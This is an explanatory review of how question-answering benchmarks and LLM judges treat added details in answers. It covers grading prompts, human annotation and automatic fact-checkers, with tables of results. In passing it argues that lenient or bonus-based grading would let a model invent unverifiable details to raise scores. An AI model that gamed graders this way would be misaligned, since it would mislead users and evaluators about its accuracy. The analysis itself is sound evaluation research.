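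A classifier could do this without verifying that the addition is true. If the reference is "evaporation" and the candidate adds that a liquid turns into a gas, the addition follows from the meaning of the word. The classifier may also have learned some school science. Neither word meanings nor school science would help it much in checking the birthday of an obscure professor.

A better test would change a single word or number in each true addition and compare the two versions directly. ROUGE-L should then be unable to separate them, and any remaining success by CAP would be more convincing evidence of knowledge. It also matters who writes the errors. BUMP, an earlier set of 889 pairs, used human writers because it had found that errors written by models differ systematically from human ones.

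### Added information in real answers

Yotkova and colleagues also collected real answers from three models to 1,000 of their questions, and annotators sorted the answers into the same eight classes. The paper's results table covers 999 answers from each model. The last column below estimates t, the share of added details that are true, as valid additions divided by all additions.

| Model | Valid additions | Invalid additions | Share valid |
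|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 213 | 6 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 114 | 7 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 225 | 16 | 93% |

Overall, 552 of the 581 additions were valid, so t is about 0.95. At that level, a benchmark that accepts every added detail does better than one that rejects them all, unless a lenient error is more than 19 times as bad as a strict one.

The same estimate for days and months, based on Ellinger and Groh's experiment, was only 0.51 to 0.73. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Yotkova and colleagues used educational questions, many of them about well-known science, rather than obscure people or dates. Their prompt also told the models to answer as if in an exam, concisely and "free of elaboration". Models that still added something may have kept to familiar facts.

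The count may also omit some false additions. Only one annotator labelled each answer, and that annotator may have overlooked errors. An answer that was both incomplete and partly false could also have only one label.

There are too few invalid additions here to test CAP properly. Valid additions from all three models had higher average CAP scores than invalid ones, by 19.1 points for Qwen but only 3.7 for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Gemini.

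### Inserting false details into correct answers

Other researchers have tested LLM judges on answers with false details inserted. How well the judges do depends partly on what they can check the details against.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) used long reference answers that already contained the details they changed. They took 100 questions with paragraph-length answers from Natural Questions. A language model paraphrased each answer, then wrote four versions with increasing numbers of errors. One question was who the United States won its independence from. The first altered version moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and the next moves it to 1781.

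They then measured how well each grader's scores tracked the number of errors. On a scale where −1 means scores always fall as errors increase, six LLM judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. RAGAS, a tool that splits the reference and the answer into separate claims and compares them, reached −0.95. These figures measure how well graders rank the versions, but not whether they would fail an answer for one wrong date.

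The date in this example is an added detail, since the question doesn't ask for it. A grader can check it only because the reference is a whole paragraph. If the reference were just "Great Britain", RAGAS would have no claim to compare the date with and would presumably count both 4 July and 5 August as unsupported.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, gave judges source passages instead. They planted one false value in a copy of the passages for each question, such as a 35% rise in attendance at women's basketball games in place of the original 48%. Models answered from the altered copy, and three judges (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) compared the answers with the original passages. The judges flagged an error 84.6% of the time when an answer adopted the false value and 66.7% of the time when it gave both the true and the false values.

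Even when given the evidence, recent judges missed about one in six planted errors. The false value was usually central to the answer. A false side detail might be easier to miss, but the experiment did not test this.

When the reference doesn't cover a claim and there is no passage to check it against, a judge has to use its own knowledge. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, using six cases that included a correct answer with a true addition and a correct answer with a false one. All seven judges got all six cases right.

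The check was deliberately simple and tested whether the judges could follow the instructions. Given the same instructions, Llama-3-8B, one of the seven judges, missed 117 of the 153 real Mistral-7B answers that a human annotator had labelled as hallucinated. In an easy example from the annotators' guide, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris, founded in 1887". Most judges will detect this error because Paris is much older.

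Valjakka and colleagues also tested the opposite change, removing elaboration from real answers. The judging prompt counted any claim that the reference didn't support as a hallucination. Of the answers that the annotator had judged factually correct, 52.9% were wrongly marked as hallucinated before the change and 23.2% after it. The extra material therefore caused many of these errors under that prompt.

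*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) tests a model's own knowledge with harder examples. A model wrote true sentences from a collection of facts and then changed one fact in each, such as a birthplace from Scotland to Ireland. A changed birthplace is much closer to a typical false detail than a nineteenth-century founding date for Paris. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to say whether each sentence contained misinformation. It caught 21.9% of the false sentences, or 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. The precision figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 4% of the true sentences, or 11% with reasoning. Newer models would probably do better because they know more.

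### Judges whose knowledge conflicts with the reference

A judge may not use its own knowledge of the true date, because its task is to compare the answer with the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow the reference or their own knowledge when the two conflict.

The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong answer. For a "random swap", they used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. For a "plausible swap", GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake. They kept only replacements that conflicted with what the judges believed.

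GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers for each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. Thirteen judges graded both candidates against each reference. A judge counted as correct if it accepted the candidate that matched the reference it was given and rejected the other, whether or not that reference was true.

The table shows the accuracy of five judges on SciQ, a set of science questions.

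| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: wrong reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

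GPT-4o mainly erred by rejecting candidates that matched the wrong reference. With random swaps on SciQ, it accepted only 14.0% of them. In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the candidate were "Bing Russell". The judge rejected the candidate, writing that the reference was wrong and the correct answer was Shere Khan.

GPT-5 followed the wrong references almost as well as the right ones, so not every judge has this weakness. The version of Qwen that reasons before answering also did much better than the standard version. Size alone did not help, since some larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones from the same family.

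Further tests suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the loss of accuracy. A judge lost almost no accuracy when the replacement reference was its own mistaken answer to the question. Losses were also small on questions about fast-changing facts, which models are less likely to have learned firmly, and larger on questions about stable facts.

#### What this implies for added details

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, using outside knowledge is an error because the judge's task is to follow the reference. But when an answer adds a detail that the reference doesn't mention, a judge without evidence can only check it against outside knowledge. It is therefore mildly encouraging that many judges use their knowledge even when they shouldn't. A judge that overrules a wrong reference about *The Jungle Book* could probably also catch a false detail about the same work.

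However, the judges relied on their own knowledge most where it was probably strongest. They are therefore likely to catch false details about famous people and stable facts, where models make fewer mistakes. If an answer gives an obscure professor's birthday, a judge may lack the knowledge to check it and rely on the reference, which gives the same year but no day. The judge would then accept the false details that models are most likely to produce. Lee and colleagues changed the main answer and did not test added details, so this remains a prediction.

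Making judges follow the reference more closely could make them worse at checking added details. Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge reduced its loss of accuracy on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but a judge that fully obeyed that instruction could not check an added detail at all. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points with random swaps but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones.

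A judge's own knowledge can also be wrong. In an example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered that Steve Carell voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Qwen3-14B, acting as the judge, accepted this as "a well-documented fact". It changed its verdict only after a web search showed that the actor was Johnny Depp. Both models belong to the same family, so they may have learned the same mistake.

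## Grading instructions: what benchmarks say about extra detail

A judge may have to accept a birthday it recognises as wrong if its instructions are to compare the answer only with the reference. Researchers write such instructions for both human and automatic graders, and many publish them in an appendix. Under these instructions, a grader treats an added detail in one of four ways. It can ignore the detail, give credit for it, penalise it unless something shows that it is true, or check it. The policy is explicit in only a few prompts, and some prompts mix two policies.

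### SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A ChatGPT model reads the question, the reference answer and the generated answer, then assigns one of three grades. An answer is "correct" if it fully contains the reference and doesn't contradict it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference in any way, even tentatively. It is "not attempted" if part of the reference is missing and nothing contradicts it.

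The grader's prompt includes worked examples, all about the names of Barack Obama's children. In one, the reference is "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama". An answer marked correct gives the daughters' names as Malia Ann and Natasha Marian, adds that people usually call them Malia and Sasha, and gives their birth dates as 4 July 1998 and 10 June 2001. The reference has no middle names or dates. The prompt lists reasons for the grade, including that the answer contains the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it. The added details are true, but the prompt does not list that as a reason.

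Suppose one digit changes, so that Sasha's birthday becomes 11 June 2001. The answer still contains both names and contradicts nothing in the reference. "Incorrect" requires a contradiction and "not attempted" requires a missing part, so only the definition of "correct" fits.

Another clause complicates this by permitting hedging and guessing as long as the answer includes the whole reference and "contains no incorrect information or contradictions". If the clause covers only hedged answers, then an answer with a wrong birthday, such as "I think they are Malia and Sasha, and Sasha was born on 11 June 2001", can't be graded correct, although the same answer without "I think" can. The hedged version doesn't fit the other two grades either, so under this reading a model would do better to state the wrong birthday without hedging.

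If the clause covers every answer, the grader should fail the answer with the wrong birthday, but it has no source to check the date against. A ChatGPT model has probably learned when the Obama daughters were born, but it is less likely to have learned much about the subjects of many SimpleQA questions, such as the one that asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

The design of the questions limits this problem. Question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". If a question asks for the day, month and year, the reference contains all three, and a wrong day contradicts it. This matters because about a third of the answers are dates.

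The instructions guard less against invented details in names. The grader must not punish typos in a name that clearly belongs to the same person, such as "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung", and it could easily excuse an invented middle name too. For numbers, the reference sets the precision. If the reference is "120k", then "124k" and "115k" are both correct, so the grader ignores any finer digits.

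Wei and colleagues checked the grader's accuracy informally by reading 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. In a separate check of the questions, another person answered 1,000 of them, and the researchers examined the 56 answers that the grader had marked incorrect. Fifteen of these were right. Their estimate of the benchmark's error rate, about 3%, assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer, which this check could not have detected.

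Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*, reprint the prompt almost word for word for a benchmark of questions about recent images. They keep the Obama example and the hedging clause. They also keep a numbering mistake from the original and say so in a note.

### What SimpleQA Verified changed

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later cleaned up the benchmark and cut it to 1,000 questions. They observed that current models often give more information than a question needs. To find out where this made grading unreliable, they collected answers from several models and used the original prompt to grade each answer ten times, with the grader's randomness set high. They then read the answers whose grades varied most.

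Correct answers with extra information were a recurring problem. One question asks who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, and the reference is "Sri Prakasa". A model gave that name but added that he served until 27 May 1950. The reference contains no dates, so the grader had to judge whether the different end date mattered, and its grades varied.

The new prompt keeps the Obama example, including the birth dates, and adds a rule that "only the direct answer matters", so extra information doesn't affect the grade unless it contradicts the reference. The researchers also rewrote the hedging clause, which no longer requires "no incorrect information". A hedged answer now has to settle on one candidate, and that candidate has to be correct. An answer that wrongly gives Sasha's birthday as 11 June is now graded correct with or without "I think", even if the grader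 could detect the error.

Haas and colleagues also corrected some of the references. Some questions asked for a month and year, or a full date, but the stored answer was more or less specific. The researchers checked the sources and made the two match. For dates, this probably helps more than any wording in the prompt, because a wrong day can contradict the reference only if the reference includes the day.

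### When ignoring the detail is reasonable

SimpleQA and its successor test whether a model can recall a particular fact. A false remark about something else doesn't change whether the model recalled that fact. Ignoring such remarks also makes grades easier to reproduce, because the verdict doesn't depend on what information the grader has about the Obama family. If nearly all added details are true, ignoring them causes few errors.

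However, leaving extra details ungraded limits what the scores mean. Both papers give hallucination as a reason for building their benchmarks, but a model can invent a birthday in every answer without losing a point, as long as the question didn't ask for one.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, use a similar rule in a study of systems that receive a question piece by piece. Their judge allows extra details that "do not change or contradict the answer". They also remove many extras before grading by requiring each model to end with a short answer line, without elaboration, and showing the judge only the answer extracted from that line. The judge would not see an invented birthplace earlier in the response, but it would see a full date on the answer line.

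*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) uses a more permissive version. Their GPT-4o judge marks an answer correct if "ANY part" of it agrees with the correct answer, and incorrect only if it matches a listed wrong answer or directly contradicts the right one.

One of their printed examples contains a false added detail. A model trained to sound warm was asked which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in. It answered Oran, Algeria, in 1936, and added the "fun fact" that his family moved to France when he was six months old. Saint Laurent grew up in Oran and moved to Paris in his late teens, but the answer still counts as correct under the judge's instructions.

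Ibrahim and colleagues tested the judge on 235 answers that two of the researchers also graded using the same criteria. The judge agreed with one researcher on 90.2% of the answers and with the other on 86.0%. All three graders followed a rule to disregard false asides, so their agreement doesn't show how many accepted answers contained one.

The study compares warm models with the originals, so the rule would bias the result only if one group added more false asides than the other. The warm models' answers were shorter on average, at 734 characters against 877, even though warm models might be expected to chat more. The direction of any bias is therefore unclear.

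### Giving credit for the detail

Someone who asks when Einstein was born may well prefer the full date to the year. A grader that ignores the difference gives developers no reason to train models to be more informative. Under Bulian and colleagues' definition, the longer answer is a full substitute for the shorter one, and Yao and Barbosa proposed giving the longer answer bonus marks.

A false date earns the same bonus for detail as a true one. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for "1879" and 1.2 for any full date in that year. A model that knows only the year gains 0.2 points by picking a day at random. Training on these scores would teach models to add details that the grader can't check.

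Giving credit for extra detail works better when the benchmark stores the more specific answer. Both GRANOLA-EQ and Ellinger and Groh's score reward a more specific answer only if it matches a stored one, so the grader doesn't have to assume the model's extra detail is correct.

### Requiring proof

The 2005 TREC question-answering track required systems to submit a supporting document with each answer. For questions with a single short answer, the main score counted only answers judged fully correct, so a right answer earned no credit if it was judged "not supported" or "not exact".

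The verdict "not supported" penalises a lack of evidence, and a system could avoid it by finding a better document. "Not exact" penalises extra text, even if all of it is true. Both verdicts made sense for systems that searched news articles and could be expected to return a short passage from one. A model that answers from memory has no document to submit, so every answer it gave would be unsupported.

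Ellinger and Groh use no documents and apply a stricter rule, which counts a model's date as wrong if it is more precise than Wikidata's. A program can apply this rule without a judge, and the rule does little harm if most of the stored dates are complete. But when Wikidata has only a year, a model loses a point for giving the correct day.

This policy generally rejects true details that the benchmark's makers didn't record. When most added details are true, the policy makes sense only if accepting a false one does much more harm than rejecting a true one, as it might with drug doses. It is hard to justify for a trivia benchmark.

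### Checking the detail

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) graded every answer twice, once ignoring added details and once checking them. Their benchmark, FreshQA, had 500 test questions, including some with answers that change over time and others that rest on a false assumption.

In the relaxed mode, the human graders accepted an answer if its main claim was correct, even if the rest contained outdated or invented information. They rejected it if the rest contradicted the main claim or changed how a reader would understand it. For example, an answer failed if it said Tesla's share price was above $200 and then gave the price as $120. In the strict mode, the graders rejected an answer for any hallucination, "no matter how minor".

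For example, one question was who won the biggest single-tournament payday in tennis history. A model correctly named Novak Djokovic but added that he won it at the 2021 Australian Open, a detail the graders classed as a hallucination. The answer passed in the relaxed mode but failed in the strict one.

The top scores in April 2023 were 46.4% under relaxed grading and 32.0% under strict grading. The two scores belong to different models, so the gap of about 14 percentage points does not show how often the best model gave a right answer that contained a false detail.

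| Model | Relaxed | Strict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.4% | 28.6% | 17.8 |
| ChatGPT | 41.4% | 32.0% | 9.4 |
| Codex | 25.6% | 25.0% | 0.6 |
| PaLM 540B, reasoning step by step | 22.8% | 15.4% | 7.4 |
| PaLM 540B, given sample questions and answers | 20.2% | 20.0% | 0.2 |

GPT-4 scores higher than ChatGPT in the relaxed mode and lower in the strict one. The ranking of the two ways of prompting PaLM, a Google model, also reverses, so a researcher choosing between them would reach opposite conclusions depending on how the graders treated extra material. Step-by-step reasoning produced more right answers but also more text in which to make mistakes.

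Even for a single model, false details account for only part of the difference between the modes. The strict mode also rejects outdated information and badly formed output, such as when PaLM continued the conversation after answering. Vu and colleagues attribute the drop for ChatGPT and GPT-4 mainly to the models' lack of current information. Their answers often began with a statement that their knowledge ended in September 2021. In the strict mode, the graders accepted such an answer only if the fact had clearly not changed since.

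This matters much more for some kinds of question than for others. GPT-4 fell from 35.2% to 4.0% on questions whose answers change every few years, but only from 69.0% to 64.3% on questions whose answers almost never change. The second drop is about six answers, or roughly 7% of those that passed in the relaxed mode, and is a better estimate of how often GPT-4 added something false to a right answer. On the same questions, PaLM lost about 22% of its accepted answers when it reasoned step by step and none when it followed the sample answers.

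Of the four policies, only checking grades extra details by whether they are true, so a benchmark meant to measure hallucination needs it. It also takes the most work. The FreshQA study used more than 50,000 human judgments, although two graders working independently seldom disagreed. Reporting both strict and relaxed scores is sensible, because the relaxed score remains comparable with other benchmarks.

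#### Instructions to check without evidence

It is much easier to write "no false claims" into a prompt, but the judge then needs a way to find false claims. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for writing new information into a model's weights, and uses SimpleQA to test whether the model retains its existing knowledge. It replaces OpenAI's long prompt with a few lines, under which an answer is incorrect if it is wrong, incomplete or contradictory, or if it "adds a false claim".

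Under this rule the altered birthday should fail. But the judge receives only the question, the reference and an extracted answer, so it has to recognise the error from memory. A program extracts only the boxed or otherwise marked final answer, or the last line if it finds none, so false claims earlier in the response go ungraded.

Zhang and colleagues use a prompt closer to the original for a different task in the same paper, grading answers about facts they had edited into the model. This prompt requires an answer to contain the reference and not contradict it, but has no rule about other false claims. An answer with the same wrong birthday could therefore fail one of the paper's tests and pass the other.

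Quiz competitions had this problem long before language models existed, since contestants often say more than they need to. Li and colleagues adapted competition rules for two matching models, CFMatch and its successor PEDANTS.

Live competitions can use a rule that accepts additions if they contradict nothing alongside one that rejects inaccurate additions. The moderator may notice a false addition, and in many competitions a team can protest a ruling and have officials look the matter up. CFMatch and PEDANTS have no protest or lookup step, and in most of PEDANTS's measured errors on real answers, it accepted answers it should have rejected.

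### The same answers under each rule

The table below applies these rules to four answers to "When was Albert Einstein born?", with "1879" as the reference. Einstein was born in Ulm on 14 March, so the last two answers each contain a false detail. The entries are the verdicts the rules require, assuming that the grader knows the truth wherever a rule depends on it and, for TREC, that the submitted document gives the year.

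FreshQA's relaxed mode and the quiz rules are both hard to apply to "10 March 1879". Relaxed mode tolerates false extras but requires the main answer to be accurate "when standing alone", and here the false day is part of the main answer. Under the quiz rules, both false details could be accepted as additions that contradict nothing or rejected as inaccurate descriptions.

| Rule | "1879" | "14 March 1879" | "10 March 1879" | "1879, in Munich" |
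|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, definitions of the grades | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Wei and colleagues, hedging clause applied to every answer | correct | correct | not correct | not correct |
| Haas and colleagues | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Handa and Azad | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | correct | correct | correct | correct |
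| Vu and colleagues, relaxed | correct | correct | unclear | correct |
| Vu and colleagues, strict | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Zhang and colleagues, SimpleQA prompt | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Yao and Barbosa, with bonus marks | correct | correct, plus bonus | correct, plus bonus | correct, plus bonus |
| TREC 2005 | correct | correct if the document gives the day | incorrect or not exact | not exact |
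| Ellinger and Groh, if Wikidata has only the year | correct | incorrect | incorrect | not covered |
| Quiz rules adapted by Li and colleagues | correct | correct | rules conflict | rules conflict |

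## Checking an added detail: annotators and automatic fact-checkers

A rule that marks "10 March 1879" wrong as Einstein's birthday works only if a person or program looks up the date, which takes a few seconds. For less famous people, the search takes longer and may find nothing, in which case the checker has to decide what to record.

### One obscure detail, step by step

Zamfir Arbore was a Romanian political activist born in the nineteenth century. Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web, wrote that he had been on the staff of *Românul*, a newspaper. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a study of biographies written by language models, describes how an annotator checked this claim. Suppose a question asks for Arbore's nationality, the reference answer is "Romanian", and a model adds that he worked for *Românul*. Judging the addition takes four steps.

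1. Identify the right person and the right newspaper. Arbore also used the surname Ralli, and both Bucharest and Arad had a newspaper called *Românul*.
2. Find a source that gives the detail. Arbore's own Wikipedia page doesn't mention the newspaper, but the page about the newspaper lists him among its staff.
3. Resolve any conflict between sources. There is none here, but dates often cause trouble. Russia and Romania kept the Julian calendar until 1918 and 1919, and in the nineteenth century it ran 12 days behind the modern one. Two sources can therefore give birthdays 12 days apart and both be right.
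4. Decide what to record. The annotator chose "not supported", probably because Arbore's own page didn't mention the job. Min and colleagues later classed this as an annotation error.

Sometimes a single source contradicts itself. In another of their examples, a Wikipedia table lists one award that Sajid Nadiadwala won for producing the film *Kick*, but the text mentions several and cites a news article that doesn't support them.

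A middle name can make the first step harder. It often distinguishes two people with the same first name and surname, so an invented one may lead the checker to the wrong person's biography.

### What annotators had, and how far they agreed

Studies of answer grading differ in how many of these steps they ask annotators to take. Many report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

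Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement in a similar way.

| Study | What the annotators had | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | Question, passage, reference, candidate | Whether the candidate can replace the reference | 92%, alpha 0.84 |
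| Kamalloo and colleagues | Question, answer, search engine | Whether the answer is correct | 86.4%, kappa 0.73 |
| Feng and colleagues | Question, answer, sources they looked up | Whether the answer is free of material errors | 89%, kappa 0.74 |
| Vu and colleagues, relaxed | Question, answer, benchmark's answers | Whether the main answer is correct | 99% |
| Vu and colleagues, strict | Question, answer, benchmark's answers | Whether every claim is correct | 96% |
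| Min and colleagues | One claim at a time, English Wikipedia | Whether Wikipedia supports the claim | 88% to 96% |
| Ellinger and Groh | Two answers to one question | Which answer is more specific | 68%, kappa 0.55 |

The rows are not a ranking of the methods, because the tasks and raters differ. Kamalloo et al. and Vu et al. graded the answers themselves, Feng et al. recruited colleagues and acquaintances, and Min et al. paid freelancers.

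Bulian and colleagues' raters had everything they needed on the screen, while Kamalloo and colleagues' two annotators had to search for information. The two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers (13.6%), mostly because the question was ambiguous, such as one about the corporate tax rate in Great Britain, asked for a list, or had an answer that changes over time. A third annotator settled the disagreements.

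Feng and colleagues had their two annotators record a source for every label and told them not to use language models. The annotators agreed less on answers where the automatic graders had disagreed, with a kappa of 0.50 on those 167 answers and 0.85 on the 233 picked at random. One annotator marked 113 of the 400 answers incorrect and the other marked 88.

Only 16 of the 400 answers ended up as abstentions or undeterminable. The annotators only had to rule out material errors, so this low figure doesn't show that people can confirm or refute nearly every added detail. They reported taking 670 and 415 minutes in total, or between one and two minutes per answer, which would seldom be enough to check a case like Arbore's.

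The figures from Vu and colleagues are evidence against the view that strict grading is unreliable. Two of the researchers independently graded 100 answers and agreed on 96% under the strict rule, only three points less than under the relaxed rule. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since most models failed most questions under the strict rule. If a quarter of the 100 answers passed, chance agreement would be 62.5% and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.89. If only a tenth passed, kappa would be 0.78. Both values are high. However, the graders had helped to design the rules, and some answers failed the strict rule for reasons that took no research to spot, such as opening with a disclaimer about outdated knowledge.

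Ellinger and Groh's annotators compared only how specific two answers were, not whether they were true. They had five options, including "equal" and "not comparable", which makes agreement harder. Still, 68% agreement suggests that people don't always agree on whether an answer adds detail, let alone whether the detail is true.

### Accuracy on claims with known answers

Annotators can agree and still all be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires claims whose answers the researchers already know. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid such claims among the others they gave to specialists.

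The specialists had doctoral-level expertise and checked AI-written research reports on questions in their own fields. A quarter of the claims they received were hidden tests. Most were sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to contain an error, and the rest were narrow claims the researchers had confirmed. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly.

In the benchmark's test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims were altered, so a person who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes. If a verdict counts only as supported or unsupported, they rejected at most 23 true claims, so they must have accepted at least 33 false ones.

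The specialists did much better when they could review an AI agent's verdict and evidence, then change their own verdict. After three rounds with progressively better agents, accuracy reached 90.9%. Specialists switched 80% of the time when they were wrong and the agent was right, and 17% of the time when they were right and the agent was wrong.

A claim in a research report can take hours to check, so these figures probably understate how well people would check birthdays. But the same kind of test would work for added details, using true and altered dates like those proposed for testing BEM.

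### Correcting answers with Google or GPT-4o

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people correct answers instead of grading them. The 150 answers were in Chinese and came from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset whose makers had selected answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. Each participant corrected 15 answers in a word processor that recorded every change. Half the participants could look things up with Google and half with GPT-4o, which also retrieved and listed articles. Four participants corrected each answer, two with each tool.

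The researchers expected GPT-4o to make people faster and more thorough than Google would, but found no significant difference. Participants took about 61 minutes with GPT-4o and 62 with Google, and deleted an average of 3,442 tokens with GPT-4o and 3,667 with Google. With only 20 people per tool, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Participants' backgrounds seemed to matter more. The 25 with a background in computer science or a related field deleted 3,246 tokens on average, while the other 15 deleted 4,068. Liu and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that most of the other 15 had studied the humanities and knew more about the history and art in the questions. The difference has a p-value of 0.035, but it was one of six comparisons of tools and backgrounds, and it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

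The study had no answer key, so it is also unclear whether people who deleted more were more accurate. In one printed example, a model gives *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and adds that it won the Palme d'Or. A participant changed the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, but that sentence no longer belonged in the answer once the title had changed.

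Correcting answers produced more consistent results than highlighting errors, the method used for Mu-SHROOM. On a scale where 1 means that all annotators treated every token alike, agreement was 0.756 for corrections and 0.462 for highlighting. Only the highlighters were limited to Wikipedia, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Names still caused disagreement. Some participants changed the spelling of the director Andrei Konchalovsky's name in Chinese characters because it differed from the spelling in the question, and others left it alone.

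### How an automatic fact-checker works

Most automatic fact-checkers split an answer into single claims and compare each one with evidence. Suppose a model is asked when Einstein was born and answers "It was 10 March 1879". A program would take these steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. This one might stay whole.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone: "Albert Einstein was born on 10 March 1879."
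3. Search for evidence, for example with the query "Albert Einstein date of birth".
4. Give the claim and the retrieved passages to a language model, which decides whether the passages support the claim.

A biography would give 14 March 1879 and not mention 10 March. Rejecting the claim also requires assuming that a person has only one date of birth. That assumption is safe, so wrong dates are relatively easy to refute. It is less safe to reject an unfamiliar middle name, because people can have several, or an unfamiliar prize, because a biography may not list them all. And if every page about a person gives only the year, the search can't confirm or refute the exact day.

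#### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues made this procedure popular in 2023. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check each biography, claim by claim, against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

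Checking by hand cost $4 per biography. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, so each claim cost 10 to 15 cents. Min and colleagues then automated the process, using InstructGPT to split each biography into claims and another language model to judge each claim against Wikipedia passages.

Retrieval brought ChatGPT's score much closer to the human one. ChatGPT gave InstructGPT's claims a score of 82.1% without retrieved passages, almost double the human figure, and 47.6% with them.

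The paper's error rate of under 2% is the gap between the automatic score and the human score for a whole system, using the best variant of the automatic checker for each system. It differs from the error rate on single claims because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in the total. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a version of the open model LLaMA did. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so they cancelled out less and its overall scores were often further from the human scores.

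SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024, using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. According to *FactBench* (2024), SAFE splits text as FActScore does, drops claims that aren't relevant to the original question, and searches for evidence on the rest. The relevance filter could discard an added birthplace before SAFE checks it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) criticises SAFE as slow and expensive, because a long response can contain hundreds of claims and each may need several searches.

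#### Newer checkers

Huang and colleagues ran SAFE and later checkers on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and compared them on 621 claims from research reports. The first four checkers in the table mostly read short search results. The others are agents that plan searches and read whole documents.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | negligible |
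| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |

By the paper's figures, about 60% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have matched or beaten the first four checkers. SAFE recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims. It would probably do better on dates, because a birthday usually appears in a single sentence, while the evidence for these claims is often spread across a document.

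DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own agent, scored 87.2% when it ran on GPT-5. On Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbots' answers, it agreed with the existing labels 82.0% of the time. The researchers re-examined the disagreements, found that many of the labels were doubtful or wrong, and put the agent's real accuracy at about 93%.

An automatic fact-checker can find the evidence it needs and still misjudge a claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker built on a small open model with 9 billion parameters, using 293 claims, some based on Wikipedia and others from real public debate. With its search limited to small collections of relevant passages, the checker found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It still made many mistakes, and its accuracy on the claims from public debate was 65.0%.

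In one case, the checker assessed the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. It found a sentence that contradicted the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

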